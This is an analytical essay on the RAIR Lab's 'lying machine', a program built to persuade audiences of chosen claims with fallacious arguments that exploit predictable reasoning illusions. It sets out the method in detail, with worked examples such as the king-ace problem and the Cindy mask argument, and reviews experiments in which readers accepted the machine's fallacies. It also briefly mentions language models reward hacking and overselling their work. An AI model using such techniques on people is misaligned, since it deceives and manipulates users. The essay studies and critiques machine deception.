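# Micah Clark's Lying Machine and the RAIR Lab's Work on Machine Deception

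## The theory: lying, sophistry and predictable errors in reasoning

The lying machine is a computer program that tries to make an audience believe a chosen proposition by giving an argument the audience will find credible, whether or not the argument is valid or its conclusion true. Micah Clark built it as a doctoral student at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and described it in his 2010 dissertation, *Cognitive Illusions and the Lying Machine: A Blueprint for Sophistic Mendacity*. *Persuasion technology through mechanical sophistry* (2008), a four-page conference paper, had already proposed giving computers the power to persuade through "illusory arguments", for good ends or bad, but did not address the ethics. In *Mendacity and deception* (2011), Clark presented the machine and his experiments with it to a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In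 2012 he and Selmer Bringsjord argued that nobody should build robots engineered to deceive, and in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024) they returned to the machine and compared it with chatbots.

Bringsjord directs the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab, which models thought and moral judgement in formal logic, using artificial languages with exact rules for what follows from what. The lab's publications include "On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect" and "Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines". Clark and Bringsjord prefer logic because a formula displays the content of a belief, so a program can inspect it and draw consequences from it. They also think that only stated rules of inference let a person or a machine judge whether a step of reasoning is correct, which a program must be able to do if it is to use incorrect steps deliberately.

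### Lying and sophistic argument

Micah Clark's account of lying rests on common ground, the understanding of context and conventions that speaker and hearer share. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker introduced the technical notion in 1978, and the psychologist Herbert Clark, in *Common Ground*, describes it as in effect the sum of what two people mutually know, believe and suppose. For Micah Clark, common ground determines what words and gestures mean and which statements carry a conventional promise of sincerity. To lie is to wilfully break the conventions behind that promise. A novelist who invents a murder is not lying, because her readers know that fiction carries no such promise.

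The lying machine breaks the promise with arguments, and Clark and Bringsjord borrow a name for this from the sophists, the teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece. Scholars dispute whether persuasion was the sophists' main aim, but this doesn't affect the definition, which relies on the idea of validity. An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. A valid argument can still have false premises, so an argument can go wrong in two separate ways, by being invalid or by starting from false premises.

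Clark and Bringsjord call an argument sophistic when the speaker hopes it will persuade an audience of its conclusion, and knows that it is invalid or has a false premise, or at least that this is quite possible. Their example is an argument for the death penalty: if milder punishments deter crime, we should not execute people; milder punishments do not deter crime; therefore we should execute people. The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise covers only the case in which milder punishments deter crime. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent. An audience that already favours the death penalty may well not notice it.

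The speaker also needs to believe that the audience does not yet accept the conclusion, normally, and that it probably will after hearing the argument. In the lying machine, these are second-order beliefs, which are about what the audience believes about the world. The machine's first-order beliefs are about the world itself.

Clark and Bringsjord offer this only as the core of a definition, and it is imprecise. Read literally, "quite possible" would include an honest campaigner who thinks her premises are likely but not certain. The definition also does not require a false conclusion, so someone who persuades people of a truth with an argument he knows is bad is still a sophist. This stretches the ordinary sense of "lying", but it fits Clark's account well enough if giving an argument carries a promise that one thinks it is good.

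Clark and Bringsjord hold that an argument draws attention away from the claim and the person making it, and towards reasons the speaker has picked. This explains why a would-be deceiver might give reasons even though a flat falsehood is less work. Suppose somebody says, "I did not eat the last cookie." The sentence contains no evidence, so the hearer has to rely on the speaker's reputation and the circumstances. If the speaker adds that Jane ate it, and that the crumbs are on her blouse if you look before she brushes them off, the hearer has something to check and a ready explanation if the crumbs are missing. For Clark and Bringsjord, it doesn't matter whether this second version is better supported. They argue from examples like this one and cite no measurements of where hearers' attention goes.

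### Illusory inferences and the king-ace problem

Bad arguments can persuade because people don't always reason logically. Clark's machine exploits cognitive illusions, which are predictable errors of judgement or reasoning that feel correct to the person making them. For example, suppose that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant drink wine, and that some of the wine-drinkers are gourmets. In a 1990 study by Jane Oakhill, Alan Garnham and Philip Johnson-Laird, which Clark and Bringsjord cite, 78% of subjects concluded unprompted that some of the Frenchmen are gourmets. This inference is invalid because the gourmets could all be Italian.

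An illusory inference is an invalid step like this one, which people reliably accept as if it were a rule of logic. Placed in the middle of an otherwise valid argument with true premises, it can carry an audience to a false conclusion. The restaurant is not an ideal specimen, however. Most people find it believable that some Frenchmen are gourmets, so they may be accepting the conclusion for its plausibility and paying little attention to the form. The king-ace problem avoids this because nobody has prior opinions about an unseen hand of cards. It runs as follows. Exactly one of these two statements about the hand is true:

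- If there is a king, then there is an ace.
- If there is no king, then there is an ace.

Nearly everybody answers yes when asked whether there is an ace in the hand. Logicians treat an "if" statement as false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. There are four possible hands to check.

| King? | Ace? | "If king, then ace" | "If no king, then ace" | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
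| yes | yes | true | true | no |
| yes | no | false | true | yes |
| no | yes | true | true | no |
| no | no | true | false | yes |

Only the hands without an ace meet the condition, so there cannot be an ace. A shorter argument is that one of the two statements has to be false, and each can be false only if the ace is missing.

Johnson-Laird's mental models theory explains why people make errors in reasoning. It holds that people reason by imagining the possibilities in which a statement is true. To save effort, they leave out the cases in which the whole statement is false and, within each case they do imagine, the parts of the statement that are false there. The table below follows the scheme for the common connectives in Johnson-Laird and Savary's *Illusory inferences* (1999); semicolons separate the imagined possibilities.

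| Statement | What people imagine | The possibilities in full |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A + B | A + B |
| A or B, or both | A; B; A + B | A + not-B; not-A + B; A + B |
| A or B, but not both | A; B | A + not-B; not-A + B |
| If A, then B | A + B; (other cases, left blank) | A + B; not-A + B; not-A + not-B |

Clark and Bringsjord formalize the middle column by treating each possibility as a partial assignment of truth values, like a row of a truth table with some entries missing. The other rows determine what a missing entry means. In "A or B, or both", the possibility that lists only A counts as denying B, because B appears in the other two. A careful reasoner can fill these gaps, but according to the theory, people soon lose track of them in all but simple cases.

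In the king-ace problem, the statements are two conditionals, "if king, then ace" and "if no king, then ace", and exactly one is true. People handle this exclusive "or" by pooling what they imagine for each conditional. For the first, they imagine a hand with a king and an ace, and for the second, a hand with an ace and no king. Both hands contain an ace, so an ace seems certain. But people overlook that when one conditional is true, the other must be false. The correct possibilities are a hand with a king but no ace and a hand with neither card, so both imagined hands are impossible.

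Johnson-Laird discovered this by accident while debugging a program that implemented the theory. For a problem of this kind, the program first concluded that there was an ace, then rejected that conclusion as invalid once the possibilities were written out in full. He searched for a bug before working the problem by hand and finding that the program was right. Until then he had supposed that people err by overlooking some of the correct possibilities, so their mistaken conclusions would at least be consistent with the premises. The program also indicated that such illusions should be fairly rare, because ignoring what is false usually doesn't cause errors.

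The main rival theories hold that the mind applies formal rules of inference, such as inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A". Valid rules yield only valid conclusions, so these theories have trouble explaining why almost everyone makes the same error. Mental models theory suits Clark's purposes better because it predicts which wrong conclusion people will draw.

Clark and Bringsjord find two errors here, each of which hides the other. People fail to infer that the ace is absent, although one of the two conditionals must be false, and they wrongly infer from the pair that it is present. If they made only the first error, they would conclude nothing about the ace. Someone who made only the second would infer both that the ace is present and that it is absent, and might then look for the source of the contradiction.

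### Reasoning or interpretation?

Sixteen Princeton students with no training in logic tried a version of the problem in which Johnson-Laird and Savary joined the conditionals with "or else" and added that there was a king. All sixteen concluded that there was an ace. Their average confidence was 4.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.3 on control problems, where the theory predicts the logically correct answer and the students nearly always gave it. They may have reasoned badly about the ace, or they may have reasoned well but understood the sentences differently from a logician.

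The phrase "or else" is ambiguous. The ace follows validly if the phrase means "and", or if people read the sentence as a programmer might, as an instruction to expect an ace if there is a king and to expect an ace otherwise. Johnson-Laird and Savary therefore replaced the phrase and told people that one clue was true and one was false. Of 20 visitors to a puzzle website, 15 still chose the ace. The other five said that there might or might not be one, and nobody gave the valid answer. The sample was small and anonymous, but the new wording leaves little room for "and". In a separate small study, people who thought aloud while solving the problems kept making the error even after a warning that the problems could be tricky. After deciding on the card, one of them said that "something is wrong somewhere – I don't know what it is".

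Even with the "or" spelled out, the answer depends on how people understand "if". Some psychologists hold that an everyday conditional is neither true nor false when its "if" part is false, much as a bet on a cancelled race is void. *Illusory inferences in conditional expressions* (Espino, Orenes and Moreno-Ríos, 2024) explains how this view, the suppositional theory, applies to the problem. If the hand has a king and an ace, the king conditional is true and the no-king conditional does not apply. If it has an ace but no king, the no-king conditional is true and the king conditional does not apply. If it has no ace, the only conditional that applies is false. One statement is therefore true in exactly the hands that contain an ace, so on this view the popular answer is not an illusion.

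This is a serious alternative, but it does not fully clear the subjects of error. If only one conditional ever applies, the other is void and never false, so no hand satisfies "one is true and one is false". People who read "if" this way must have ignored the half of the instruction about falsity, which is also what people neglect according to mental models theory.

Better evidence comes from illusions that contain no "if". Johnson-Laird and Savary told 40 students that only one of two statements was true: that Albert or Betty or both were present, and that Charlie or Betty or both were present. They added that Albert and Charlie were absent. 85% concluded that Betty was there, although her presence would make both statements true. When students were instead told that Albert and Betty were absent, 98% correctly named Charlie. The Betty problem is a slightly odd test because its premises contradict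 one another. An earlier problem, from Johnson-Laird and Savary's *Illusory Inferences about Probabilities* (1996), has consistent premises. Students had to say whether a king or an ace was more likely to be in a hand, given that only one of two statements was true: the hand has a king or an ace or both, or it has a queen or an ace or both. The ace is impossible, since it would make both statements true. On this problem and a companion built from conditionals, 21 of 24 students at least once chose as more likely a card that could not be in the hand.

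In their 2024 experiments, Espino and colleagues gave the king-ace problem to Spanish undergraduates, telling them that one premise was true and the other false. In two experiments with about 80 people each, 69% and 56% chose the ace, while 8% and 10% gave the valid answer. When the wording was changed to "there is a king only if there is an ace", which logicians treat as equivalent to "if there is a king, then there is an ace", most people (64% in one experiment and 60% in another) said that there might or might not be an ace. Mental models theory had predicted this change, because it holds that "only if" makes people imagine the case with neither card from the start. Espino and colleagues treat this as evidence against the suppositional theory, though they had to supply its prediction for "only if" themselves. Mental models theory, which they prefer, did worse with "if and only if". It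 predicted a clear majority for the ace, but the answers split almost evenly between "ace" and "may or may not". After seeing this result, they suggested that some people fill in the missing case for this wording.

Interpretation matters, since rewording a premise without changing its logic changes the answer most people give, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Although Johnson-Laird and Savary make no strong claim about where understanding ends and reasoning begins, they report that everyone who fell for an illusion they posed informally eventually saw the error, which those people would not have made if they had merely meant something else by "if".

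A related objection to the machine's arguments is that a listener who already believes both conditionals may hear "at least one of these is true" as a clumsy way of asserting both, which would make the conclusion follow. Clark and Bringsjord reply that such a listener has gone beyond the common ground of the argument, the facts all parties have agreed on, and that the same mistake would be dangerous in instructions for defusing a bomb. They add that arguments of this form in Clark's dissertation still persuaded people when the content was innocuous. That answers the worry about listeners' prior opinions, but a listener could still interpret "if" in an unorthodox way whatever the content, even when the argument is about a hand of cards.

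## The working system: how the machine builds a misleading argument

The lying machine starts with a goal of the form "persuade the audience of X", where X is a claim about the world. It stores its first-order and second-order beliefs separately. According to *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*, it uses correct logic to work out whether X follows from its first-order beliefs or contradicts them. This gives the machine its own view of X but does not change its goal.

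The program then reasons from the beliefs it ascribes to the audience, using correct logic to work out what the audience ought to conclude and mental models theory to predict what the audience will probably conclude. If the program can make a convincing case for X from those beliefs alone, it builds the argument.

Clark and Bringsjord presume that an argument is more credible when it starts from what the audience already accepts. Restricting the machine to such premises also means it doesn't have to establish any facts. It can use a premise that contradicts its own beliefs, as long as the audience believes that premise. But if the machine is wrong about what the audience believes, its argument may start from a premise the audience rejects.

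*Persuasion technology through mechanical sophistry* stated the condition for deception in symbols. Let Γ be the machine's beliefs about the world and Σ the beliefs it ascribes to the audience. The machine can deceive the audience about a sentence s when Γ ⊬ s (s does not follow from Γ by correct logic) but Σ ⊢ToM s (s follows from Σ by the machine's model of human reasoning). "ToM" stands for "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think. The condition covers cases in which the machine's beliefs either imply that s is false or leave it open whether s is true.

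Clark and Bringsjord have described several versions of the program. Some keep simple databases of beliefs, while others use richer logics that can express beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. The program's versions of mental models theory also vary, for instance in how they treat "if" and "not". Some can represent more or less skilled reasoners. In 2008 the plan was to ask each person a few diagnostic questions and pick the version that best matched their reasoning.

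### Four kinds of argument

The machine aims for arguments that seem valid to the audience, so it can produce any of these:

| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | Starts from true beliefs that machine and audience share | Starts from at least one false belief that the audience already holds |
| **Fallacious argument** | Leads to a truth by a faulty route | Leads to a falsehood, in the worst case from premises that are all true |

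Suppose the machine's goal is to persuade Tom that the library is closed when it is open. If Tom wrongly thinks today is Sunday and knows that the library closes on Sundays, the machine can use a valid argument based on those beliefs. If all his relevant beliefs are true, no valid argument from them can lead to a false conclusion, so the machine needs an invalid step that he will accept.

The machine can give a fallacious argument for a true claim. It selects arguments for credibility, so it may choose a faulty shortcut over a correct proof that is harder to follow. When the argument is valid and its premises are true, the machine is explaining something. Clark and Bringsjord concentrated on falsehoods in 2008 because they thought a machine able to persuade people of falsehoods could also persuade them of truths.

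### The search for the cheapest argument

The program searches for an argument by building a network of possible lines of reasoning. Each node is a set of mental models, the possibilities that people imagine for a statement. The program starts with a node for each premise and adds nodes in two ways. It can combine two sets of possibilities, roughly as a person does on learning that two statements are both true. It can also draw a conclusion when one set already contains another.

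Given the premises "there is a king" and "if there is a king, then there is an ace", the program represents the first as the possibility "king" and the second as "king + ace" along with some cases left blank. It combines them to get "king + ace" and concludes "ace".

Combining requires two nodes, so a link in this network can run from a pair of nodes to a third. Mathematicians call such a network a hypergraph and a route through it a hyperpath. A hyperpath includes every premise and intermediate step needed to reach the conclusion, so each hyperpath to X is an argument for X.

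The program scores each hyperpath by difficulty and chooses the one with the lowest score. The score reflects known predictors of how hard an inference is, such as how many alternative possibilities a person has to keep in mind and how many items each contains. Clark and Bringsjord say they use difficulty as a stand-in for lack of credibility for engineering convenience, and they call the link between the two a hypothesis. The program ranks only steps that mental models theory already predicts people will accept, so a step that is easy to follow but plainly wrong should not be in the network.

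The 2008 paper measured credibility differently. It defined the credibility of a step as how often people make that inference unaided, and the credibility of an argument as the probability that a listener accepts every step it needs. Clark and Bringsjord called this model "quite impoverished" and did not expect it to predict real acceptance rates. They only needed it to rank arguments correctly, and the same is true of the later measure.

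Even the order could be wrong if people judge other people's reasoning differently from how they reason themselves. For example, people seldom infer "A or B" from "A" on their own, but in 2008 Clark and Bringsjord suspected that they would more often recognise the step as valid when somebody else took it. According to the 2024 article, people don't find such conclusions particularly credible either. This supports the link between difficulty and credibility, though only for one kind of inference.

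According to Clark and Bringsjord, their way of assigning costs keeps the search tractable because the time it takes grows only as a polynomial in the size of the hypergraph. Other cost rules can make the search much harder. If a step used in several places were counted only once, for example, the lowest-cost way to reach one conclusion could depend on what else the argument needed, and the program might have to compare a vast number of combinations. The search is much easier when the cost of a conclusion depends only on the costs of the nodes it comes from and is never lower than any of them. A program can then settle the lowest-cost nodes first and never revisit them, as route-planning software does with towns. However, the polynomial limit is relative to the size of the hypergraph, which can itself grow very quickly as the premises mention more facts.

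Stating every node in a hyperpath would be tedious, so the program labels each node as spoken or silent. People who argue "if A then B; A; therefore B" don't usually describe the combined possibility "A + B", and the machine leaves that node silent too. It then merges and reorders steps, generates candidate wordings and selects among them. Clark and Bringsjord concede that the prose is not very polished, since the project did not focus on style.

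### Cindy and the mask

The 2024 article's main example is an argument about whether a woman called Cindy needs to wear a mask. It begins by saying that we can all agree that at least one of these statements is true:

- If Cindy has recovered from COVID-19, then she poses little threat to others.
- If Cindy has had a COVID-19 vaccine, then she poses little threat to others.

It adds two premises. The first is that if Cindy poses little threat to others, she does not need a mask. The second is that, according to her medical records, she has recovered from COVID-19 or had a vaccine, and possibly both. The argument is that she poses little threat if she has recovered, and little threat if she has had the vaccine, so she poses little threat either way and does not need a mask.

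The fault is in the use of "at least one". Both statements are false only if Cindy has recovered, has had the vaccine and is still a threat. Saying that at least one is true rules out this case and no other. Writing R for "recovered", V for "vaccine" and S for "little threat", the opening premise therefore amounts to:

(R → S) or (V → S), which is equivalent to (R and V) → S.

In other words, recovery and vaccination together make her safe. The reader hears the stronger claim that either one suffices:

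(R → S) and (V → S), which is equivalent to (R or V) → S.

The medical records establish only "R or V", which is enough for the stronger claim but not for the one the argument makes. The table below gives the cases in which Cindy poses a threat and the records are correct.

| Recovered? | Vaccine? | "If recovered, little threat" | "If vaccine, little threat" | At least one true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
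| yes | no | false | true | yes |
| no | yes | true | false | yes |
| yes | yes | false | false | no |

The top row is Clark and Bringsjord's counterexample. Cindy has recovered but has not had the vaccine, and recovery has not made her safe, although the vaccine would have. The premise about masks covers only people who pose little threat, so it leaves open whether she needs one. At least one of the two protections works and Cindy has at least one, but she may not have the one that works.

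Readers miss this because "little threat" appears in both of the possibilities they imagine, just as an ace does in the king-ace problem. The ace they infer in that problem is impossible, however, while the conclusion here is merely unproved. A hurried reader could easily mistake the argument for a valid one, since it would be valid if the opening said "both" instead of "at least one", or if the records showed that Cindy had recovered and also had the vaccine.

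The argument would also be valid on the suppositional theory of "if". If Cindy has only recovered, the vaccine statement is void, so the recovery statement must be the true one. But most people would probably read these statements as claims about what recovery and vaccines do, which can be true or false regardless of Cindy's own history, and on that reading the counterexample still holds.

### Does the machine itself deceive?

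Clark and Bringsjord call the lying machine "a genuine artificial sophist" because it represents beliefs and goals and builds its arguments by reasoning over them. They don't consider large language models genuine sophists. These models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Clark and Bringsjord accept that chatbots produce convincing sophistic arguments, but say that "intention, belief, and reason are all absent". In their view, language models are tools that people can use to deceive, and their output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

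In *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, Caminada defines lying as asserting p while knowing that p is false, and bullshitting as asserting p without knowing whether it is true. If we treat the lying machine's beliefs as knowledge, it lies when those beliefs contradict X. When they don't settle whether X is true, as the 2008 condition allows, the machine is bullshitting about X by these definitions, even if it knows that its argument is invalid.

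Clark and Bringsjord describe the lying machine as trying to produce arbitrary beliefs without concern for sincerity or truth, so concern for truth does not distinguish it from a chatbot. The difference they need is that the machine has a representation of what is true, which a language model lacks.

They include an objection to this contrast. The objector asks what counts as a sufficient representation of belief, and whether a system needs a "belief box" containing explicit sentences. The objector also asks why, if it does, beliefs written into a chatbot's instructions would not qualify, and why humans would qualify at all.

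Clark and Bringsjord reply that people think before they speak. Suppose someone tells you that all zeepers are meepers and that Ellie is a zeeper. If they later ask whether Ellie is a meeper, you can say yes and explain why, because you already had the information in mind, separately from your answer. The lying machine stores "Daniel believes that all zeepers are meepers" as a formula in which the parts of the thought are visible. They argue that a language model holds only numbers, because its neural network turns the sentence into a list of numbers and irreversibly loses its content.

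The claim about irreversible loss now looks wrong. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reviews research showing that those numbers contain information about truth. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that models represent whether a statement is true along a roughly straight line in their internal activity. Li and colleagues (2023) had shown that shifting the activity along such a line can make a model's answers more truthful, so the information affects what the model says. Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that further training can implant false beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge, although beliefs that contradict basic facts about the world remain brittle.

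Behaviour also provides evidence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether treating a model as having beliefs helps predict what it will do. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player secretly works against the rest, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case, they asked the model 16 questions, some requiring a probability and others a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict the answers they had held back.

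For highly capable models, these predictions put answers in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained roughly 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The results were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the method still worked on kinds of decision and subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it. A single underlying estimate of how likely something is explains this consistency more simply than association between words, though such association could produce some of it.

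Smolin and Wilder also let models reason in writing before answering, then started several independent continuations from the same point. They found that the inferred beliefs changed meaningfully during this reasoning, so thinking before speaking no longer separates people from language models as cleanly as the zeeper example suggests.

The doubts about reasoning have held up least well. In 2024 Clark and Bringsjord cited Konstantine Arkoudas's *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) as a reason to think that language models could not yet produce sophisticated sophistry. Models now write long mathematical proofs that proof-checking software accepts line by line. This meets Clark and Bringsjord's own standard for a correct step of reasoning.

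The remaining dispute is largely about the word "belief". Smolin and Wilder draw on interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. They leave open whether this is the right account of belief. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, similarly held that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs to a machine, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. In a 1976 draft of the same paper, he called this legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. On accounts like these, the lying machine and the best language models can both have beliefs.

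Clark and Bringsjord can accept all the measurements and still insist that a belief must have a visible logical structure, which a direction in a network's activity lacks. But nobody has found formulas written in the brain, so this requirement makes the objector's question about humans harder to answer. The zeeper example uses what people can do as evidence that they have beliefs, and language models can do it too. A stricter critic might deny that either kind of machine has beliefs, arguing that the lying machine's formulas are about Cindy only because its programmers read them that way.

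Even on the generous view that a language model has beliefs, it is not necessarily a sophist, because Clark and Bringsjord's definition also requires beliefs about the audience and about the quality of the argument. Smolin and Wilder measured beliefs about kidneys, werewolves and experiments, and in the Werewolf games they always put the model in the position of an honest player. Their method could be extended to test whether a model has a stable estimate of what its listener believes, or of whether a step in its own argument is valid.

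Intention is harder to establish. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, an opinion piece, accepts that models oversell their work and engage in "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. But it suggests that they lack a dishonest person's coherent motive. If so, such behaviour can mislead people without being part of a plan to change their beliefs. The lying machine's plan is explicit, because every argument starts from a stated goal of persuasion.

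Clark and Bringsjord expect future systems to combine that explicit goal and a model of the audience with a chatbot's command of language. They see Meta's CICERO, which negotiates with other players in the strategy game Diplomacy, as a precursor. But AI systems can mislead people without any such advance. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

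## The experiments: did people believe the machine?

Most of the psychology behind the lying machine comes from studies in which people draw their own conclusions, but the machine's success depends on how people judge a conclusion that somebody else has argued for. In *Persuasion technology through mechanical sophistry*, Clark and Bringsjord predicted that if people regularly reach a wrong conclusion unaided, they will accept it even more readily after reading an argument that uses the same flawed reasoning. They had little evidence for this because psychologists had largely ignored tasks in which people judge someone else's argument.

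The prediction could have failed, because a reader who would never question her own hunch might notice the same mistake when an argument spells it out. Clark ran two experiments to test the prediction and wrote in 2011 that they confirmed the machine's arguments are "in fact, deceptive".

### Judging one argument

Clark's subjects worked on short, multi-step reasoning problems. Half were control items, on which mental models theory predicts that people will give the logically correct answer. The rest were experimental items, on which the theory predicts that people will answer incorrectly. One group solved the problems alone. Clark asked two other groups to act as graders of other people's answers and gave them arguments to judge. One group read hand-written arguments that conflicted with both logic and mental models theory. The other read the machine's arguments, which were valid on control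 items and fallacious on experimental items.

Clark measured the machine's influence by the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on control items minus accuracy on experimental items. Someone who gets 90% of the control items right and 40% of the experimental items right has a gap of 50 points. A perfect logician has no gap, and someone who guesses has no gap on average. Someone who always gives the answer the theory predicts has a gap of 100 points.

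| Group | Task | People | Mean accuracy gap | Theory's answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solved the problems alone | 24 | 22.2 points | 61% |
| B | Judged hand-written arguments | 20 | 32.1 points | 66% |
| C | Judged the machine's arguments | 20 | 68.3 points | 84% |

The gaps come from *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*. The group sizes follow from the thresholds that Clark and Bringsjord report for a significant difference between two groups, which depend on group size. Sizes of 24, 20 and 20 reproduce these thresholds exactly. The last column is an estimate that assumes two possible answers to each problem, as in the second experiment.

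Clark compared the groups with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks everybody by score and checks whether the groups' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. The machine's readers differed significantly from each other group in their gap and their accuracy on experimental items. The other two groups did not differ significantly from each other. With all 64 people ranked from least to most accurate on the experimental items, the reported differences imply an average rank of about 20 for the machine's readers, 35 for readers of the hand-written arguments and 41 for people working alone. Group membership accounts for just under a quarter of the variation in these ranks, which is a large effect for a short argument, though people within each group still varied a good deal.

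On control items, people who read the machine's arguments were slightly but not significantly more accurate than the other groups. Clark and Bringsjord think the test was insensitive and that the other groups' accuracy was already too high to leave much room for improvement. The machine's readers made extra mistakes on the problems where the theory predicted them, but the arguments did not make them worse at reasoning in general.

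The gap also implies that people who read the machine's arguments got at least 68.3% of the experimental items wrong, because nobody can score above 100% on the control items. People working alone probably did far better. If they got 90% of the control items right, they also got about 68% of the experimental items right. In that case, the machine's arguments lowered accuracy on the experimental items from about 68% to at most 31.7%, so they did more than reinforce mistakes people were already making.

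This is good evidence for the 2008 prediction, but it is a little awkward for mental models theory. Nearly everybody gets the king-ace problem wrong without help, whereas Clark's problems seem to have misled people working alone much less often. One possible reason is that a problem with several steps gives people more chances to get lost before they reach the tempting inference. People who are lost will guess, which narrows the gap in accuracy between control and experimental items. The machine's argument leads them through the steps, which would raise their accuracy on control items and lower it on experimental ones.

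Clark and Bringsjord also write that readers of the machine's arguments "chose the proffered answer more than twice as often" as the other groups. This does not follow from the gaps. Someone who chooses the theory's answer half the time has a gap of zero, so doubling the gap does not double the number of such choices. By the estimates in the table, the machine's readers chose the theory's answer about 1.4 times as often as people working alone and 1.3 times as often as readers of the hand-written arguments. On the experimental items alone, the machine's readers may well have chosen it twice as often as people working alone. They could have chosen it twice as often as readers of the hand-written arguments only if those readers got more than about 96% of the control items right. "Proffered" is also the wrong word for people working alone, since nobody had offered them an answer.

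Readers rated their agreement on a seven-point scale, and they generally disagreed with the hand-written arguments and agreed with the machine's. This rules out the explanation that people will agree with any argument they are shown. But the hand-written arguments violated both logic and ordinary intuition, so it was easy to be more persuasive than they were. The experiment does not show whether the machine is more persuasive than a person who is trying to write a persuasive fallacy.

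The experiment also can't separate the effect of an argument from the effect of seeing an answer. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, cites psychological studies suggesting that mere exposure to an argument can make it more believable because it becomes familiar. A fourth group, told only what answer somebody else had given, would have helped separate the two effects. The hand-written arguments might also help if, on experimental items, they used bad steps to reach the same wrong answer as the machine. People's resistance to them would then suggest that the machine's reasoning mattered. If they argued for the right answer instead, the two groups of readers saw different answers as well as arguments of different quality. Clark and Bringsjord's description fits either design.

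They found that people who agreed more with the arguments had wider gaps, and concluded that the more agreeable an argument is, the more likely people are to accept its conclusion. If Clark pooled all 40 readers, the reported statistic corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54. Part of that correlation would reflect the difference between the groups, because the machine's readers both agreed more and had wider gaps. The influence could also run the other way, since people who have already settled on an answer tend to like arguments for it.

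Confidence was high in every group and did not correlate with accuracy or agreement. The machine's readers made many more mistakes than everyone else but were about as confident.

### Choosing between two arguments

In the second experiment, subjects read two arguments for each problem, one for each possible answer, and judged which was correct. On control items, they compared the machine's valid argument with a hand-written one that violated both logic and mental models theory. On experimental items, they compared the machine's fallacious argument with a valid hand-written one.

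The mean accuracy gap was 54.8 points, so by the same reasoning as before, people must have preferred the machine's fallacy to the valid argument on at least 54.8% of the experimental items. Across both kinds of item, they agreed with the machine about 77% of the time. There were probably few subjects again, though the test result Clark and Bringsjord report would be impossible with fewer than 14.

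This result is more worrying because these people had also read a correct argument. Their gap was narrower than the 68.3 points in the first experiment, so the valid argument may have helped somewhat, but it was still more than twice the gap of the people who had worked alone. Reading both sides seems to have left people more vulnerable to the illusion than reading neither. The comparison between the two experiments is rough, since their problems and subjects may have differed. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a bad argument does little harm when a good one appears beside it.

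A problem with the design, however, is that the machine wrote one side of every pair and a person wrote the other, so people may have been responding partly to how the arguments were written. They also agreed more with the machine's arguments on control items. They could have done so because they liked its style or because they recognised that its arguments on those items were valid, and we can't use the control items to tell which.

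Polished prose is unlikely to be the reason, since Clark and Bringsjord admit that the machine's writing could be better. Length, layout and the number of unstated steps are more plausible. The machine also searches for the argument that is easiest to follow, while a valid argument for an unintuitive answer has to take readers through possibilities they find hard to keep in mind. Some of the machine's advantage may therefore come from ease of reading. This is hardly a flaw for Clark's purposes, because the machine is built to find easy arguments. But it matters if we want to know whether people prefer fallacies to valid arguments that are equally clear. To test that, one person could write both arguments in the same format, or an editor could rewrite both without knowing which was valid.

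Clark and Bringsjord say that the machine's sophisms remain potent "even in the face of valid rebuttals". "Rebuttal" is a strong word for the competing arguments as they describe them. A valid argument for the opposite answer shows that something is wrong with the fallacy, but not necessarily what. In the king-ace problem, for instance, one could argue that there is no ace because one of the conditionals must be false. A real rebuttal would add that the other side had treated both conditionals as true. Johnson-Laird and Savary found that people can come to see such mistakes, so a rebuttal that identifies the faulty step might work much better than the arguments Clark's subjects read.

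Confidence was again high on both kinds of item. Clark and Bringsjord infer that people did not find the experimental items harder and did not know that their biases were being exploited. The ratings support the first inference fairly well but are weaker evidence for the second, because people can suspect a trick and still feel sure they saw through it. Asking them afterwards whether any arguments had seemed misleading would be a more direct test of the second.

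### From puzzles to convictions

Clark used innocuous subject matter, as in the original problem about a hand of cards. This makes it easier to attribute people's mistakes to the form of the argument. Using logic puzzles also lets researchers prove which beliefs are false, something Jones and Bergen point out that studies of deception require and that is often difficult in practice.

But people have little reason to resist a conclusion about a hand of cards, since they lose nothing by accepting it and it doesn't conflict with anything else they believe. Tests with such content can show that the form of the argument about Cindy and the mask is tempting, but not that the argument would change the mind of somebody who already had strong views about masks.

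It is hard to say whether real opinions would make the machine more or less persuasive. A reader who welcomes the conclusion may check the argument less carefully, while one who dislikes it has a motive to look for the flaw. The machine tries to start from premises its audience already accepts, but people may still reject the conclusion, or give up a premise when they see what follows from it. They can't sensibly give up a premise in a puzzle, because the premises are stipulated.

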